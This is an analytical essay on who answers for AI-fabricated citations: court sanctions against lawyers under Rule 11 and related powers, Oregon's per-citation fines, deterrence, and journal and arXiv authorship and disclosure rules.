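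In the central passage, quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *Senior judges fire warning over misuse of AI before courts*, the judges wrote that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their work. Those sources include the National Archives' database of judgments, the official law reports and the databases of reputable legal publishers. Lawyers who rely on someone else's research have the same duty. Keystone Law's *What does Ayinde tell us about the use of AI* quotes the judges as writing that Forey could have searched the National Archives' website or gone to the library of her Inn of Court, and that she had given no coherent explanation of what happened.

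The English duty covers advice to clients as well as court documents, so a solicitor can breach it in a letter that no judge sees. Under the *Lnu* reasoning, a lawyer breaches the duty only by filing. But an American lawyer who gave a client unchecked advice would probably breach the duty of competence, so the practical difference is smaller than it looks. Courts in both countries also distinguish between relying on a client for facts and relying on one for law. The law firm in *Business Guides* could at first trust what its client said about the client's own directory. A solicitor has no similar reason to trust a client's legal research, because knowing the law is the solicitor's job.

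### Why the signer answers

The argument behind these decisions is that the signer is responsible for the content, whatever the tool did, because the court relies on the signature, the signer can check the document, and the effort of checking is small compared with the harm a fabricated claim can do.

**The court relies on the signature.** Bush quotes a Supreme Court remark that the system works only if lawyers and courts can "rely on one another's representations". Michael Wilner's near miss in *Lacey* is good evidence that judges rely on them. Courts cannot depend on opposing lawyers to point out fake cases. The government's lawyers did not do so in *Lnu*, and in *Noland*, according to the law firm McGuireWoods, the other side's lawyers seemed unaware of the fake cases until the court raised the issue.

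Judges can check citations themselves, and courts could soon run every filing through software. A court that did this would no longer need a lawyer's word that a case exists. It would still need the lawyer's word that the case supports the argument and that the brief describes the evidence correctly, which are the hardest things to check automatically.

The signer can nearly always check citations, because most decisions are available on free websites, and a lawyer who cannot find an opinion can leave it out. Facts are harder to check because the lawyer may have only the client's word for them. Rule 11 allows for that, but it does not excuse mistakes about facts that are in the court file. Hersh's brief, for example, wrongly denied that the other side had ever formally served a Rule 11 motion.

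**Checking is cheap compared with the harm.** Suppose a brief cites 30 cases. Confirming that they exist might take a minute each, or half an hour in total. Reading enough of each case to confirm what it holds might take ten minutes, or five hours in total. If a model invents a share *p* of its citations, and the errors are independent of each other, the chance that at least one of the 30 is fake is

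1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰.

At the 6.57% rate that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1, the chance is about 87%. Even if a better model invented only 1% of its citations, the chance would be 26%. Avoiding a risk of that size is worth half an hour. A fake citation wastes the judge's and the opponent's time and can damage the client's case. In *Whiting*, the court had to verify every citation in the briefs to decide on the penalty.

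The five hours of reading are more open to dispute, since a lawyer who works alone for poor clients may use AI because five hours are hard to find. But a lawyer who wrote the brief without AI would also have to read the cases. The duty limits how much time AI can save, but it adds no work for a careful lawyer.

These premises support a duty to check but not to guarantee accuracy. They don't justify punishing a lawyer who read the opinion in a reputable source and was still deceived. They also don't establish that only the signer should be held responsible. A court can hold the signer accountable without deciding whether the company that made the tool was also at fault.

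### Harder cases

A brief may cite a fake case for a correct rule of law. The opening brief in one of the *Whiting* appeals cited *Jones v. Hamilton County* for the standard that appeals courts use to review certain penalties. The volume and page numbers led to unrelated cases from another court. A real *Jones v. Hamilton County*, decided a year later than the brief claimed, does state that standard. But the brief also cited *Jones* as holding that people without lawyers are exempt from those penalties, when the court in the real case had upheld one. Someone who checked only the standard of review might have dismissed the problem as a wrong page number.

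A lawyer who cites a fabricated case for a correct rule of law has an argument based on the wording of Rule 11. The signer certifies that the "legal contentions" are warranted by existing law, and a correct rule is part of existing law whatever the brief cites for it. This argument fails more easily on appeal, because the appellate rules separately require citations to authorities. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that a fabricated case is not an authority, so Sethi had supplied none. Finding the real case is the lawyer's job, and it made no difference to the judges that the points were minor or undisputed. A trial judge could reach the same result by treating the existence of the case as a factual claim without evidence, which is sensible but stretches the text of Rule 11 a little.

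**A false quotation from a real case** can be a breach, even though it may look like a smaller fault. Sethi quoted *Kamalthas v. INS* as stating that a finding against an asylum seeker's credibility is not necessarily a "death knell" for a claim under the torture convention. The words come from a different decision, though *Kamalthas* broadly supports the idea. The judges counted this as a breach because Sethi could have cited the right case and did not. They conceded that a quotation can end up next to the wrong citation when a lawyer rearranges sentences, but Sethi had not offered that explanation, so they did not decide how they would have treated it. Bush similarly left typing errors and sloppy citations out of his count. The concession seems right, but it would not have helped Hersh, who had 16 false quotations and no believable account of where they came from.

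An error can also come from **a paid legal database**. Hersh blamed "publicly available versions" of the cases and named several well-known services. Elrod and her colleagues checked the summaries of the cited cases on CourtListener, Justia and FindLaw and found none of the false quotations. Google Scholar has no summaries. Two of the other services Hersh named, Casetext and vLex, are generative AI products, and the court thought it misleading to call their output a version of a case.

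A legal publisher may now sell court opinions and an AI tool that writes answers about them under one subscription. A lawyer may reasonably trust the opinions, which the publisher copies from the courts, but the AI's answers need checking against those opinions, even if the publisher is reputable. If the publisher's own record of a case is wrong, as in *Gharavi v. Google*, a lawyer who relied on it has a real defense under Rule 11.

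**A litigant without a lawyer** signs under Rule 11 too. These litigants account for well over half of the American entries in Charlotin's database. The same standard applies to them, but it requires only an inquiry that is reasonable under the circumstances, and under the notes to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, judges may consider a person's lack of legal advice or training. The professional duties of competence and candor bind only lawyers.

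The premise that the signer can check is weaker for people who represent themselves. Almost anyone can search a free website for the name of a case, but most people lack the training to work out whether a real case supports an argument. Courts could fairly expect everyone to do the search and be more forgiving about misread cases, but they have not settled on such a line. In *Al-Hamim v. Star Hearthstone* (2024), a Colorado appeals court only warned a man who had represented himself and apologized for his fake citations. In *Ferris v. Amazon.com Services* (2025), a federal court in Mississippi made another self-represented litigant pay the costs that his fabricated citations had caused the company.

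### Do courts need a new certificate?

The Fifth Circuit once proposed requiring all filers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. Thirteen judges, professors and practitioners sent comments, and many argued that existing rules already required accurate filings. The court dropped the proposal and posted a reminder on its website instead. Elrod defended that choice in *Fletcher* but also wrote that the problem was getting worse.

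Several local courts in Florida had begun to require people to disclose their use of AI, each in its own way. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026) ended these requirements from June 15 and replaced them with a statewide rule that does not mention AI. Everyone who signs a filing in the state's courts, including people without a lawyer, now represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited".

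The Ninth Circuit was wise not to require lawyers to disclose AI use. If it had, Sethi could have honestly certified that his firm did not use AI, because he believed its ban was working. A promise that the cited cases exist would have been false whatever he believed about the drafting, and he could have discovered that by looking them up. Disclosure also becomes less informative as AI spreads into ordinary research services, because nearly every lawyer will have to disclose using it.

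Florida's wording also covers a fake case cited for a correct rule, because the signer now vouches for the citation as well as the argument. It is less clear about misattributed sources, since "accurately cited" could mean that the name and page number are right, or that the case supports the point.

A more serious problem is that the new promise is absolute. Signers vouch for the grounds of the document only to the best of their knowledge, information and belief, but the same rule's line about authorities has no such qualification. Read literally, that line means that a lawyer who honestly relies on a publisher's mistake has made a false representation. Under the rule, courts "may" impose sanctions, so a sensible judge would not sanction that lawyer, but the text itself would have protected the lawyer if it had required only a reasonable inquiry.

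For lawyers, the change adds little to what the appeals courts already demand. Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025) reports that a California appeals court held the signing lawyer responsible for a brief's inaccuracies regardless of whether AI was used. The court needed no special certificate to do so. The strongest argument for Florida's rule is that it may help people without lawyers. They are unlikely to have read *Whiting* or *Noland*, but may learn from one plain sentence, if they notice it, that they have to look up the cases they cite.

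The Ninth Circuit has tried a narrower form of certification. For two years, Sethi, Rounds and every lawyer at their firm must include a statement under penalty of perjury in each new filing. In it, they must disclose whether they used generative AI and which tool, and affirm that the signer has personally reviewed the document and confirmed that its citations and quotations refer to existing authority.

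## How courts match the penalty to the lawyer's state of mind

In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit's discipline also included a six-month suspension from practice before the court. Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026) reports that the judges attributed its severity to a "repeated failure of candor". Two weeks earlier, a federal judge in Louisiana had fined a lawyer $1,000 for a motion with seven false or misrepresented quotations. The penalties differed partly because of what the lawyers knew and did. Judges can also draw on several powers, each of which requires its own level of fault.

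### The fault each power requires

| Power | Fault required | Typical penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 11, on an opponent's motion | No reasonable inquiry; bad faith is unnecessary | Reprimand, fine, opponent's legal fees |
| Rule 11, on the judge's own initiative | Conduct "akin to contempt" or subjective bad faith, depending on the region | Reprimand, fine paid to the court |
| The court's inherent power | Bad faith or its equivalent | Legal fees, removal from the case, suspension from that court, loss of the case |
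| Professional discipline | Varies with the duty breached | Reprimand, suspension, loss of license |

An opponent who files a Rule 11 motion has the least to prove, because a lawyer can break the rule through carelessness alone. But the opponent must send the motion to the lawyer at least 21 days before filing it, and cannot file it if the lawyer withdraws or corrects the paper in that time.

A judge who raises the matter does not have to offer those 21 days, so appeals courts require more fault in such cases, though they disagree about how much. In the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, the conduct must be "akin to contempt". Judge Anna Manasco of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama explained in *Rivera v. Triad Properties Corporation* (2026) that the judge need not find that the lawyer was dishonest. In New York's federal courts, the judge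 must find subjective bad faith, according to Judge Katherine Polk Failla in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd. v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026). A lawyer who sincerely trusted a chatbot would therefore have a better defense in New York's federal courts than in those of the Eleventh Circuit.

Inherent power is the authority judges have over their own proceedings even without a written rule. Manasco relied on it in 2025 in *Johnson v. Dunn*, where three Butler Snow lawyers filed two motions with five case citations that ChatGPT made up. Midpage's *Johnson v. Dunn* explains that Rule 11 does not cover motions about the exchange of evidence, as these were, and that Alabama's candor rule applies only to knowing misstatements.

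It is less clear whether recklessness counts as bad faith. In *Rivera*, Manasco quoted one Eleventh Circuit decision that finds bad faith when a lawyer "knowingly or recklessly" makes a frivolous argument, and a later one in which the judges called simple recklessness only a starting point. New York judges can partly get around this problem with the doctrine of conscious avoidance, which Judge Castel used against Steven Schwartz.

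State disciplinary bodies decide whether a lawyer keeps their license. Carelessness can be enough to breach the duty of competence, but not the duty of candor. Federal judges can also suspend lawyers from practicing in their courts. The Eleventh Circuit has held that the closer a penalty comes to suspension, the more the judge should look for an improper motive.

### Oregon's price list

The smallest fines do not closely track the lawyer's state of mind. *Conn. Atty Fined $500 For AI-Generated Errors In Wage Suit* (Sawicki, 2025) reports that a Connecticut judge noted a solo lawyer's remorse and fined the lawyer $500 for a brief full of false citations. The Louisiana lawyer already knew that his first draft contained fabricated quotations, because a law clerk had caught them. He asked the chatbot Claude to correct the errors, then filed the result without reviewing it. AFP's *Courts cracking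 down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* reports that in May 2026 Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. The judge still granted part of the motion.

Oregon's Court of Appeals has tried to make fines more predictable. In December 2025, Chief Judge Lagesen (2025), in *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC*, set a price of $500 per false citation, and double that amount for a false quotation or a misstated rule of law. For a brief with *c* false citations and *q* false quotations or statements of law, the fine in dollars is

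500*c* + 1,000*q*.

The brief in *Ringo* had two fabricated cases and one false statement of law, so the lawyer paid $2,000. Lagesen did not decide whether he had been negligent or reckless. She noted that his apology came without a clear explanation, and she endorsed these sums only for what appeared to be a first offense.

She gave no reason for making the penalty for a false quotation twice that for a nonexistent case. A good reason is that false quotations are harder to detect, so a higher penalty makes up for the lower risk of getting caught.

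*Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, was the first big test of the formula. The plaintiffs' three briefs cited 15 nonexistent cases and contained eight fabricated quotations attributed to real authorities. Federal judge Mark Clarke ordered the lead lawyer to pay $15,500, which is $500 for each nonexistent case and $1,000 for each fabricated quotation. The formula still leaves some choice about what to count. Clarke did not charge for three more false quotations attributed to nonexistent cases, which would have raised the fine to $18,500.

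Oregon's judges also don't apply the standard fines mechanically. William Ghiorso filed a brief with at least 15 fabricated citations and nine fabricated quotations, for which the standard fines total $16,500. The Court of Appeals limited his fine to $10,000, partly because he gave a detailed explanation and introduced new office procedures. ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases* adds that the court also noted his serious health problems. In May 2026 the Oregon Court of Appeals (2026) ordered a plaintiff to pay only $500 in total for several fabricated cases, although she had not clearly accepted responsibility.

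Oregon courts have also imposed penalties heavier than those on the price list. In April 2026, Lagesen (2026) ordered one side's lawyers in *Williams v. Honl* to pay $8,044.25 of their opponent's fees. In June, the state's Supreme Court dismissed a petition because of false citations, according to OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026).

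### What lawyers do after someone notices

The heaviest penalties have gone to lawyers who hid or repeated their errors. In *Rivera*, Joshua Watkins filed a brief on May 3, 2025, that contained several false citations. One was to a supposed Utah decision on sloppy formatting, but the real case of that name came from Florida and did not mention formatting.

About four hours later, Watkins emailed the judge's staff a version with some citations removed or changed. When Manasco asked about AI, he replied that a lawyer had verified every citation. He then blamed a computer error, opposing counsel and the court's staff, and falsely claimed to have kept his clients informed. Manasco found his misrepresentations were at least knowing. She suspended him from practicing in her district for three months, removed him and his firm from the case, and referred him to the licensing authorities. He and the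 firm also had to pay their opponents' fees of about $47,000, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI "Hallucinated Cases" Lead to $47K Sanctions* (2026).

The same judge had been milder in *Johnson*. She reprimanded the three Butler Snow lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the bar. According to her order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, she decided against suspending them because of an independent investigation their firm had commissioned. In *Rivera* she contrasted Watkins with lawyers who had accepted responsibility and done the work to show that their mistake was a lapse. This is the closest comparison available, though not an experiment, because one judge applied the same analysis to both cases.

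On the day Manasco decided *Rivera*, Judge Terry Moorer in southern Alabama ordered Franklin Eaton Jr. to pay $55,597 in *Heimkes v. Fairhope Motorcoach Resort*. The sum covered 218.9 hours the other side spent on his misstatements of law. Moorer had issued two orders about the false authorities, but Eaton never corrected all of the errors. The judge called this "more than mere recklessness" and recommended that the Alabama State Bar find Eaton incompetent to practice. Excerpts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *$55K Sanctions Related in Part to AI-Hallucination-Filled Court Filings* (2026) show that Moorer was also reacting to years of poor work by Eaton, including a trial presentation that took about 12 days instead of two.

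In *Couvrette*, after the defendants pointed out the fake cases, the lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, deleted them but left the legal claims they had supported. Clarke wrote that Brigandi had "attempted a coverup" instead of a correction. In addition to the $15,500 fine, Clarke ordered $94,704.38 in legal fees, 15% of it payable by a local lawyer who had exercised no oversight, and dismissed the claims permanently. Vaquill found that the total of $110,204.38 was the largest American penalty in Charlotin's database as of October 2026.

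Steven Feldman, the defense lawyer in *Flycatcher*, kept making the same error. By his own count, 14 of the 60 cases in his June 2025 brief did not exist. Another defendant's lawyer sent him a list of the errors, and the judge ordered him to explain. His explanation attributed a quotation to *Mata v. Avianca* that actually came from a law firm's article about the case. In August, days before the hearing, he submitted a proposed brief with another nonexistent case. Judge Failla entered a default judgment against his client, so the client lost without a ruling on the merits of its defense. In October 2026 she ordered Feldman to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed his use of AI, noting that he had given them the "runaround" (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*).

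A federal court ordered Cleveland lawyer Arleesha Wilson to produce four cases that did not exist. She instead filed 1,395 pages of other case law, then brought three different cases to the contempt hearing, and admitted using AI only when the judge asked. The court fined her $7,500. On November 24, 2026, the Ohio Supreme Court suspended her indefinitely. The suspension was for more than the fake cases, since the complaint covered five client matters, including a neglected roofing dispute that led to a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

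Under Rule 11, courts judge lawyers by what they did when they filed the paper. Later behavior still matters a great deal, for two reasons. Lying about a citation is a new breach, covered by the duty of candor. Judges also treat later behavior as evidence of what the lawyer was thinking at the start. The second reason is weaker, because a frightened lawyer may lie about an honest mistake.

The committee that drafts the federal rules lists other considerations in its notes on Rule 11: whether the misconduct was willful or negligent, whether it formed a pattern, how much it disrupted the case, whether the person has legal training, and what sum would deter someone with their resources. The two lawyers fined $15,000 each in *Whiting v. City of Athens* had been disciplined before. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* (2026) reports that one had received a public censure for lack of candor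 and that a trial court had suspended the other for five years for lying to it.

Judges are generally more lenient with candid lawyers, but the size of a fine is a poor measure of how honest the lawyer was. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a 2025 case in Wyoming, eight of the nine cases cited did not exist. The lawyer who drafted the motions was honest about it, withdrew them and paid the other side's fees. The judge fined him $3,000 and removed him from the case. Another lawyer, Heather Hersh, was evasive about 21 false quotations and misstatements, yet the Fifth Circuit fined her less, $2,500. The judges said her fine would probably have been smaller if she had accepted responsibility.

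A lawyer who knowingly submits fabricated material can still avoid a fine. The judge in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) found that Rudy Renfer, then a federal prosecutor, had knowingly submitted a brief with fabricated quotations and had not been candid about it. The judge wrote that such conduct would ordinarily justify serious sanctions, but issued only a public reprimand because Renfer had already suffered professionally.

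### Whether publicity makes carelessness reckless

"Ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse", Judge Edwards wrote in the Louisiana case, and many judges now reason the same way. By 2026 courts, bar associations and newspapers had been warning lawyers about invented cases for three years. If every lawyer has heard the warnings, then filing a chatbot's citations unchecked, which was negligent in early 2023, is now reckless, because the lawyer is knowingly ignoring a serious risk.

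The claim that every lawyer has heard the warnings is the weak step in this argument. Publicity shows only what a lawyer should have known, although a judge may fairly expect a lawyer who claims ignorance to support that claim with evidence. Personal warnings are much stronger proof of knowledge, because the judge doesn't have to assume that the lawyer followed the news. The Louisiana lawyer knew that his own draft had contained fabricated quotations, and Feldman had both his opponent's list and the judge's order.

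A lawyer can also know about the risk and wrongly believe that they have dealt with it. Someone who pays for a legal research tool with linked citations may think that only general chatbots invent cases. That belief is careless, but it is not the same as ignoring the danger. Feldman said he had AI programs review his brief in three rounds. Failla did not believe most of his account and found that he had knowingly chosen flawed methods. With a more credible lawyer, the same facts might support only a finding of negligence.

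Conscious avoidance is even harder to prove from publicity alone, because the lawyer must have been aware of a high probability that the brief contained false citations. At the error rate that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1, an unchecked brief with 30 citations very probably contains a fake. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of a fake is only about one in four, which few people would call a high probability. Better models could therefore make bad faith harder to prove, even as the risk becomes more widely known. Filing the brief unread would still be negligent, and negligence is enough for an opponent's Rule 11 motion.

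### Do penalties deter?

Manasco wrote in *Rivera* that if fines and embarrassment worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite". UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) counts 367 federal cases in 2025 and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026, more than twice the monthly rate.

Those numbers can't show whether the penalties work, because nobody knows how many cases there would have been without them. Suppose the number of AI-drafted filings triples in a year while fear of punishment halves the share with fabricated citations. The number of cases would rise by 50% even though the penalties had worked. If judges and opponents also became twice as likely to notice a fake, the number would triple. The counts also include many people without lawyers, who have no law license to lose and may never have heard of *Couvrette*.

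The delay between a filing and its penalty also makes it hard to tell whether penalties deter lawyers. Watkins filed his brief almost eleven months before Manasco punished him, and Feldman waited more than seven months for his penalty. Decisions from early 2026 therefore mostly concern briefs written before the large penalties of that March, and cannot show whether those penalties worked. Charlotin's quarterly numbers fell later in the year, but the cause could be deterrence, better models or slow recording.

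Dollar totals are no more reliable. ComplexDiscovery puts American sanctions in the first quarter of 2026 at $145,000 or more, with just $250 for February, but the Fifth Circuit fined Hersh $2,500 that month. The two Alabama fee awards would add over $100,000 to the total.

A fine alone may be too weak to deter lawyers from filing unchecked citations. At GPT-5.1's error rate, an unchecked brief with 30 citations contains about two invented cases, which would bring a fine of about $985 under Oregon's schedule. Two of the defense lawyers in *Heimkes* charged $205 an hour. At that rate, spending half an hour confirming that the cases exist would cost about $103, and spending five hours reading them would cost $1,025. If courts caught one such brief in ten, the expected fine would be about $99, slightly less than the cost of even the quick check, so a lawyer who cared only about money would do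 neither.

In *Couvrette*, Clarke similarly feared that lawyers who knew the fine for a fake citation might decide it was worth paying, so he added the defendants' fees to the penalty. Manasco also wanted to make the misconduct unprofitable. At the same one-in-ten risk of being caught, a $50,000 fee award has an expected cost of $5,000. Courts could also raise that risk. If software helped them catch nine such briefs in ten, the expected cost under Oregon's current fines would rise from $99 to about $887. Catching more lawyers seems fairer than making an example of the few who get caught now.

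Courts also have to collect the money. By June 12, 2026, Brigandi had not paid his $15,500, and Clarke's court ordered Brigandi to explain why it should not hold him in contempt. He later asked the court to dismiss the sanctions order and said he had never used AI. Wilson had agreed to pay her fine at $250 a month over two and a half years, but had made no payment by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026.

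### Clients who did nothing wrong

Rule 11 does not let a judge fine a client for a lawyer's baseless legal arguments, but the client can still lose the case, which may cost far more. In *Flycatcher*, Failla made no finding that Feldman's client, Affable, had done anything wrong. She relied on *Link v. Wabash*, a 1962 Supreme Court decision under which clients are bound by what their lawyers do. Before ending a case, New York's federal judges weigh five factors (bad faith, harm to the other side, a pattern of misconduct, whether anyone corrected it, and the risk of more), which do not include whether the client was to blame.

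The Tenth Circuit, which covers several western states including Colorado, asks judges to consider the litigant's own culpability. Its test, set out in *Maturin v. T-Mobile* (2025), allows permanent dismissal only as a last resort. In *Couvrette*, a case from another circuit, Judge Clarke found that the client, Joanne Couvrette, had probably used AI to draft the briefs herself, and he took this into account when he dismissed her claims.

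Other judges have tried to spare the client. Lagesen struck the brief in *Ringo* but allowed a new one within 28 days. If the same lawyer stayed on the case, he had to certify that he had read every source and had not used generative AI to draft the new brief. Moorer decided *Heimkes* on its merits before dealing with Eaton's conduct. Removing a lawyer can still hurt the client. Manasco called Watkins's clients victims and did not penalize them, but their case was in disarray and they could not return to the firm that had brought it.

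Failla could have protected her court by removing Feldman, which would have let Affable try to defend itself through another lawyer. She considered milder penalties and concluded that his repeated disregard of warnings ruled them out. That disregard is a strong reason to stop Feldman from filing anything more, but a weaker reason to make Affable lose. Affable may be able to sue him for malpractice, but it could collect only what he can pay. The couple in the Ohio roofing dispute won a malpractice judgment against Wilson, who still owed more than $647,000 in judgments when the court suspended her.

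## Why a model cannot be an author and what human authors answer for

A judge who finds a fake case in a brief can question the lawyer who signed it. A scientific paper instead has a list of authors, which may run to thousands of names. Soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, several papers named it as a co-author, so journals had to decide what being listed as an author means.

### Four criteria

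Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must do all of the following:

1. contribute substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analyzing or interpreting the data;
2. draft the work, or review it critically for important intellectual content;
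3. give final approval to the version the journal will publish;
4. agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by ensuring that questions about the accuracy or integrity of any part are properly investigated and resolved.

Anyone who meets only some of these belongs in the acknowledgments. Authors should also know which co-author is responsible for which part.

A language model can analyze data and write a draft, so it could arguably meet the first two of ICMJE's criteria for authorship. ICMJE excludes chatbots because they "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023), which advises journals and publishers, agrees and adds that a model cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement because it is not a legal entity. Both bodies hold the human authors responsible for everything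 in the paper, including any part a model wrote.

### The accountability argument

The reasoning behind these rules is that an author must be able to answer for the paper, and only a moral agent can do that. A moral agent is a being that can understand a duty and act on it. Current models are not moral agents, so they cannot be authors.

Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, apply this argument to systems that can plan a study, analyze the results and write the paper with little supervision. They compare such a system to a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The parent is to blame for not supervising the child. They add that authors must consent to publication, which a system without values of its own cannot do. They admit that philosophers disagree about whether machines could have moral understanding,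 and don't rule it out in future systems.

A simpler version of the argument avoids that dispute. When a journal asks about a fake reference, a model can generate a perhaps convincing explanation, but it has no job, grant or reputation to lose if the explanation is false. Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and got the answer yes, but the court penalized only him and his colleagues for the fake citation.

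In their *Editors' statement on the responsible use of generative AI technologies*, a group of bioethics editors worried that the argument might settle the question by "sheer stipulation", since it simply reserves authorship for members of the moral community. Resnik and colleagues give the reason this definition needs. If nobody can reproduce a result, or an image looks fabricated, someone has to answer for it, especially when patients may be harmed. That is a good reason to have at least one accountable person on every paper, but it doesn't show that every author must be accountable for the whole paper.

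In *Responsibility is not required for authorship* (2024), the philosopher Neil Levy thinks many human authors could not meet a standard that required them to vouch for a whole study. In a large medical study, the person who analyzed the data may barely understand the hypothesis, and a doctor at one hospital cannot vouch for data from another. Sometimes nobody can vouch for the whole study. Levy sees three options. Journals could drop accountability as a criterion, which might let some models qualify as authors. They could enforce it strictly, and many researchers would lose their authorship. Or they could hold each author accountable only for their own contribution, which would still exclude models because a model cannot answer even for its own part.

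Holding authors accountable for their own parts is the best of these options, but a reference list may not be any one author's part. *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science* deals with this by also requiring at least some authors to make sure that questions about any part of the paper get resolved.

### A dead co-author and a consortium

Suppose a researcher designs an experiment, collects half the data and writes most of a draft, then dies before her colleagues finish the paper. Read literally, the ICMJE criteria exclude her as an author, because she can neither approve the final version nor agree to be accountable. She would go in the acknowledgments, where ICMJE also wants authors to report writing help from AI. That seems unfair. ICMJE warns researchers not to disqualify colleagues by denying them the chance to approve a paper, but her colleagues did not deny her that chance.

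If a researcher who can no longer answer for her work can still be an author, a model cannot be excluded simply because it will never answer a journal's letters. Unlike a model, she could answer for her work while she was doing it. She had a duty to record her data honestly and could have lost her position for breaking it. Her colleagues can fairly credit her for that work, but they have to check her references themselves and answer for them. An author must therefore have been able to answer for their own contribution, and every paper needs someone who can answer for it now.

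A consortium, such as the group running a large clinical trial, can be named in the list of authors under ICMJE rules. The person submitting the paper must identify the members who take responsibility as authors, and each of them must meet all four criteria. A group's name cannot understand a duty any more than "ChatGPT" can, but it stands for people who have read and approved the paper, and "ChatGPT" does not.

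A research agent may one day do nearly all the work on a study, so that no person has contributed enough to qualify as an author. Resnik and colleagues would then require people to do more, for example by auditing the data or repeating an experiment. An audit is what a paper written by a model most needs, since it could catch invented data as well as invented references, although adding work to a sound study just to give it an author is a little odd.

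### Disclosing AI use and checking the output

Journal policies often tell authors in the same paragraph both to disclose that they used AI and to check what it produced. In January 2026 ICMJE added a section, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, that makes people responsible for the accuracy of AI-assisted content and separately asks them to disclose which tool they used and why.

Disclosing the use of a language model and checking its output are separate duties, and an author can fulfill one without the other. One researcher might disclose that ChatGPT helped to find related work but fail to check its output, and so cite three articles that do not exist. Another might check every source and publish an accurate paper, but break the disclosure rule by never mentioning that ChatGPT rewrote every paragraph. Disclosure helps readers judge how the authors did the work and who deserves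 credit for it, but the authors still have to check that their references exist.

Journals may still punish the second researcher more severely. Library Learning Space (2025) reports that COPE's new guidelines call for journals to retract, or formally withdraw, a published paper when they find misrepresentation, such as undisclosed AI use. A journal that applied this literally would retract the accurate paper, but might only correct the one with three fake references.

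In August 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* told authors not to use AI to generate references, according to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026). An editor can hardly tell whether AI generated a reference to a real paper, so the ban will mostly matter when a reference is fake, and authors already had a duty to prevent fake references.

### Did the policies change behavior?

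He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, compared 5,114 leading journals with and without AI policies. In January 2025, 3,585 of them (about 70%) had a policy. Of these, 3,556 allowed AI use if authors disclosed it, 27 banned it and two allowed it without disclosure. He and Bu estimated how much AI-written text appeared in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025. Their statistical method measures AI use across groups of papers and cannot identify it in a particular paper. They repeated the analysis with three other detection methods.

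AI-written text increased from 2023 on, at about the same rate in journals with and without an AI policy. This is limited evidence that the policies failed, because nearly all of them permitted AI and were not trying to reduce its use. He and Bu also did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, so they could not compare the same journal before and after. Too few journals banned AI outright for them to study bans separately.

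He and Bu's second result is a better test of disclosure rules. They searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, or 0.1%, disclosed using AI for writing. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025, but they estimated that in early 2025 about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it. Two-thirds of the 76 papers came from journals with a policy, but about 70% of all the journals had one, so there is little sign that a policy made authors more likely to disclose, although the sample overrepresents open-access publishers.

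More authors disclose using AI when they submit a paper. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) reports rates of 3.3% to 5.7% for submissions to the JAMA Network and BMJ journals. He and Bu looked only for statements in the methods and acknowledgments of published papers, so they would have missed disclosures in cover letters or submission forms. Even these higher figures are probably too low.

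He and Bu suggest that authors may be unsure what they have to disclose, or may fear that reviewers will think less of their work. Alex Glynn, a critic quoted by The Scientist, called the failure to disclose "a lie". But Glynn also wanted publishers to drop vague exemptions for "light editing", which suggests that some authors are unsure of the rules. The study does not show whether policies make authors check their references, because it measured only AI use and disclosure.

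### arXiv's one-year ban

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computing section, announced that arXiv would ban authors for a year if a submission contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a model's output. His examples, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026), were hallucinated references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an instruction to fill in a table with the real numbers.

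Authors may still use AI. According to The Next Web, arXiv imposes a ban only after a moderator finds the evidence and a section chair confirms it. One offense is enough, but authors can appeal. After the ban, Dietterich said, they would have to get each new paper accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference before posting it on arXiv. By July this condition was milder. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that it would apply "in a number of cases", typically for three papers.

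The ban generally covers all authors, because arXiv holds co-authors jointly responsible if they agreed to be listed. For a collaboration of thousands, arXiv lets the group identify the member who posted the paper without clearance and impose the main penalty.

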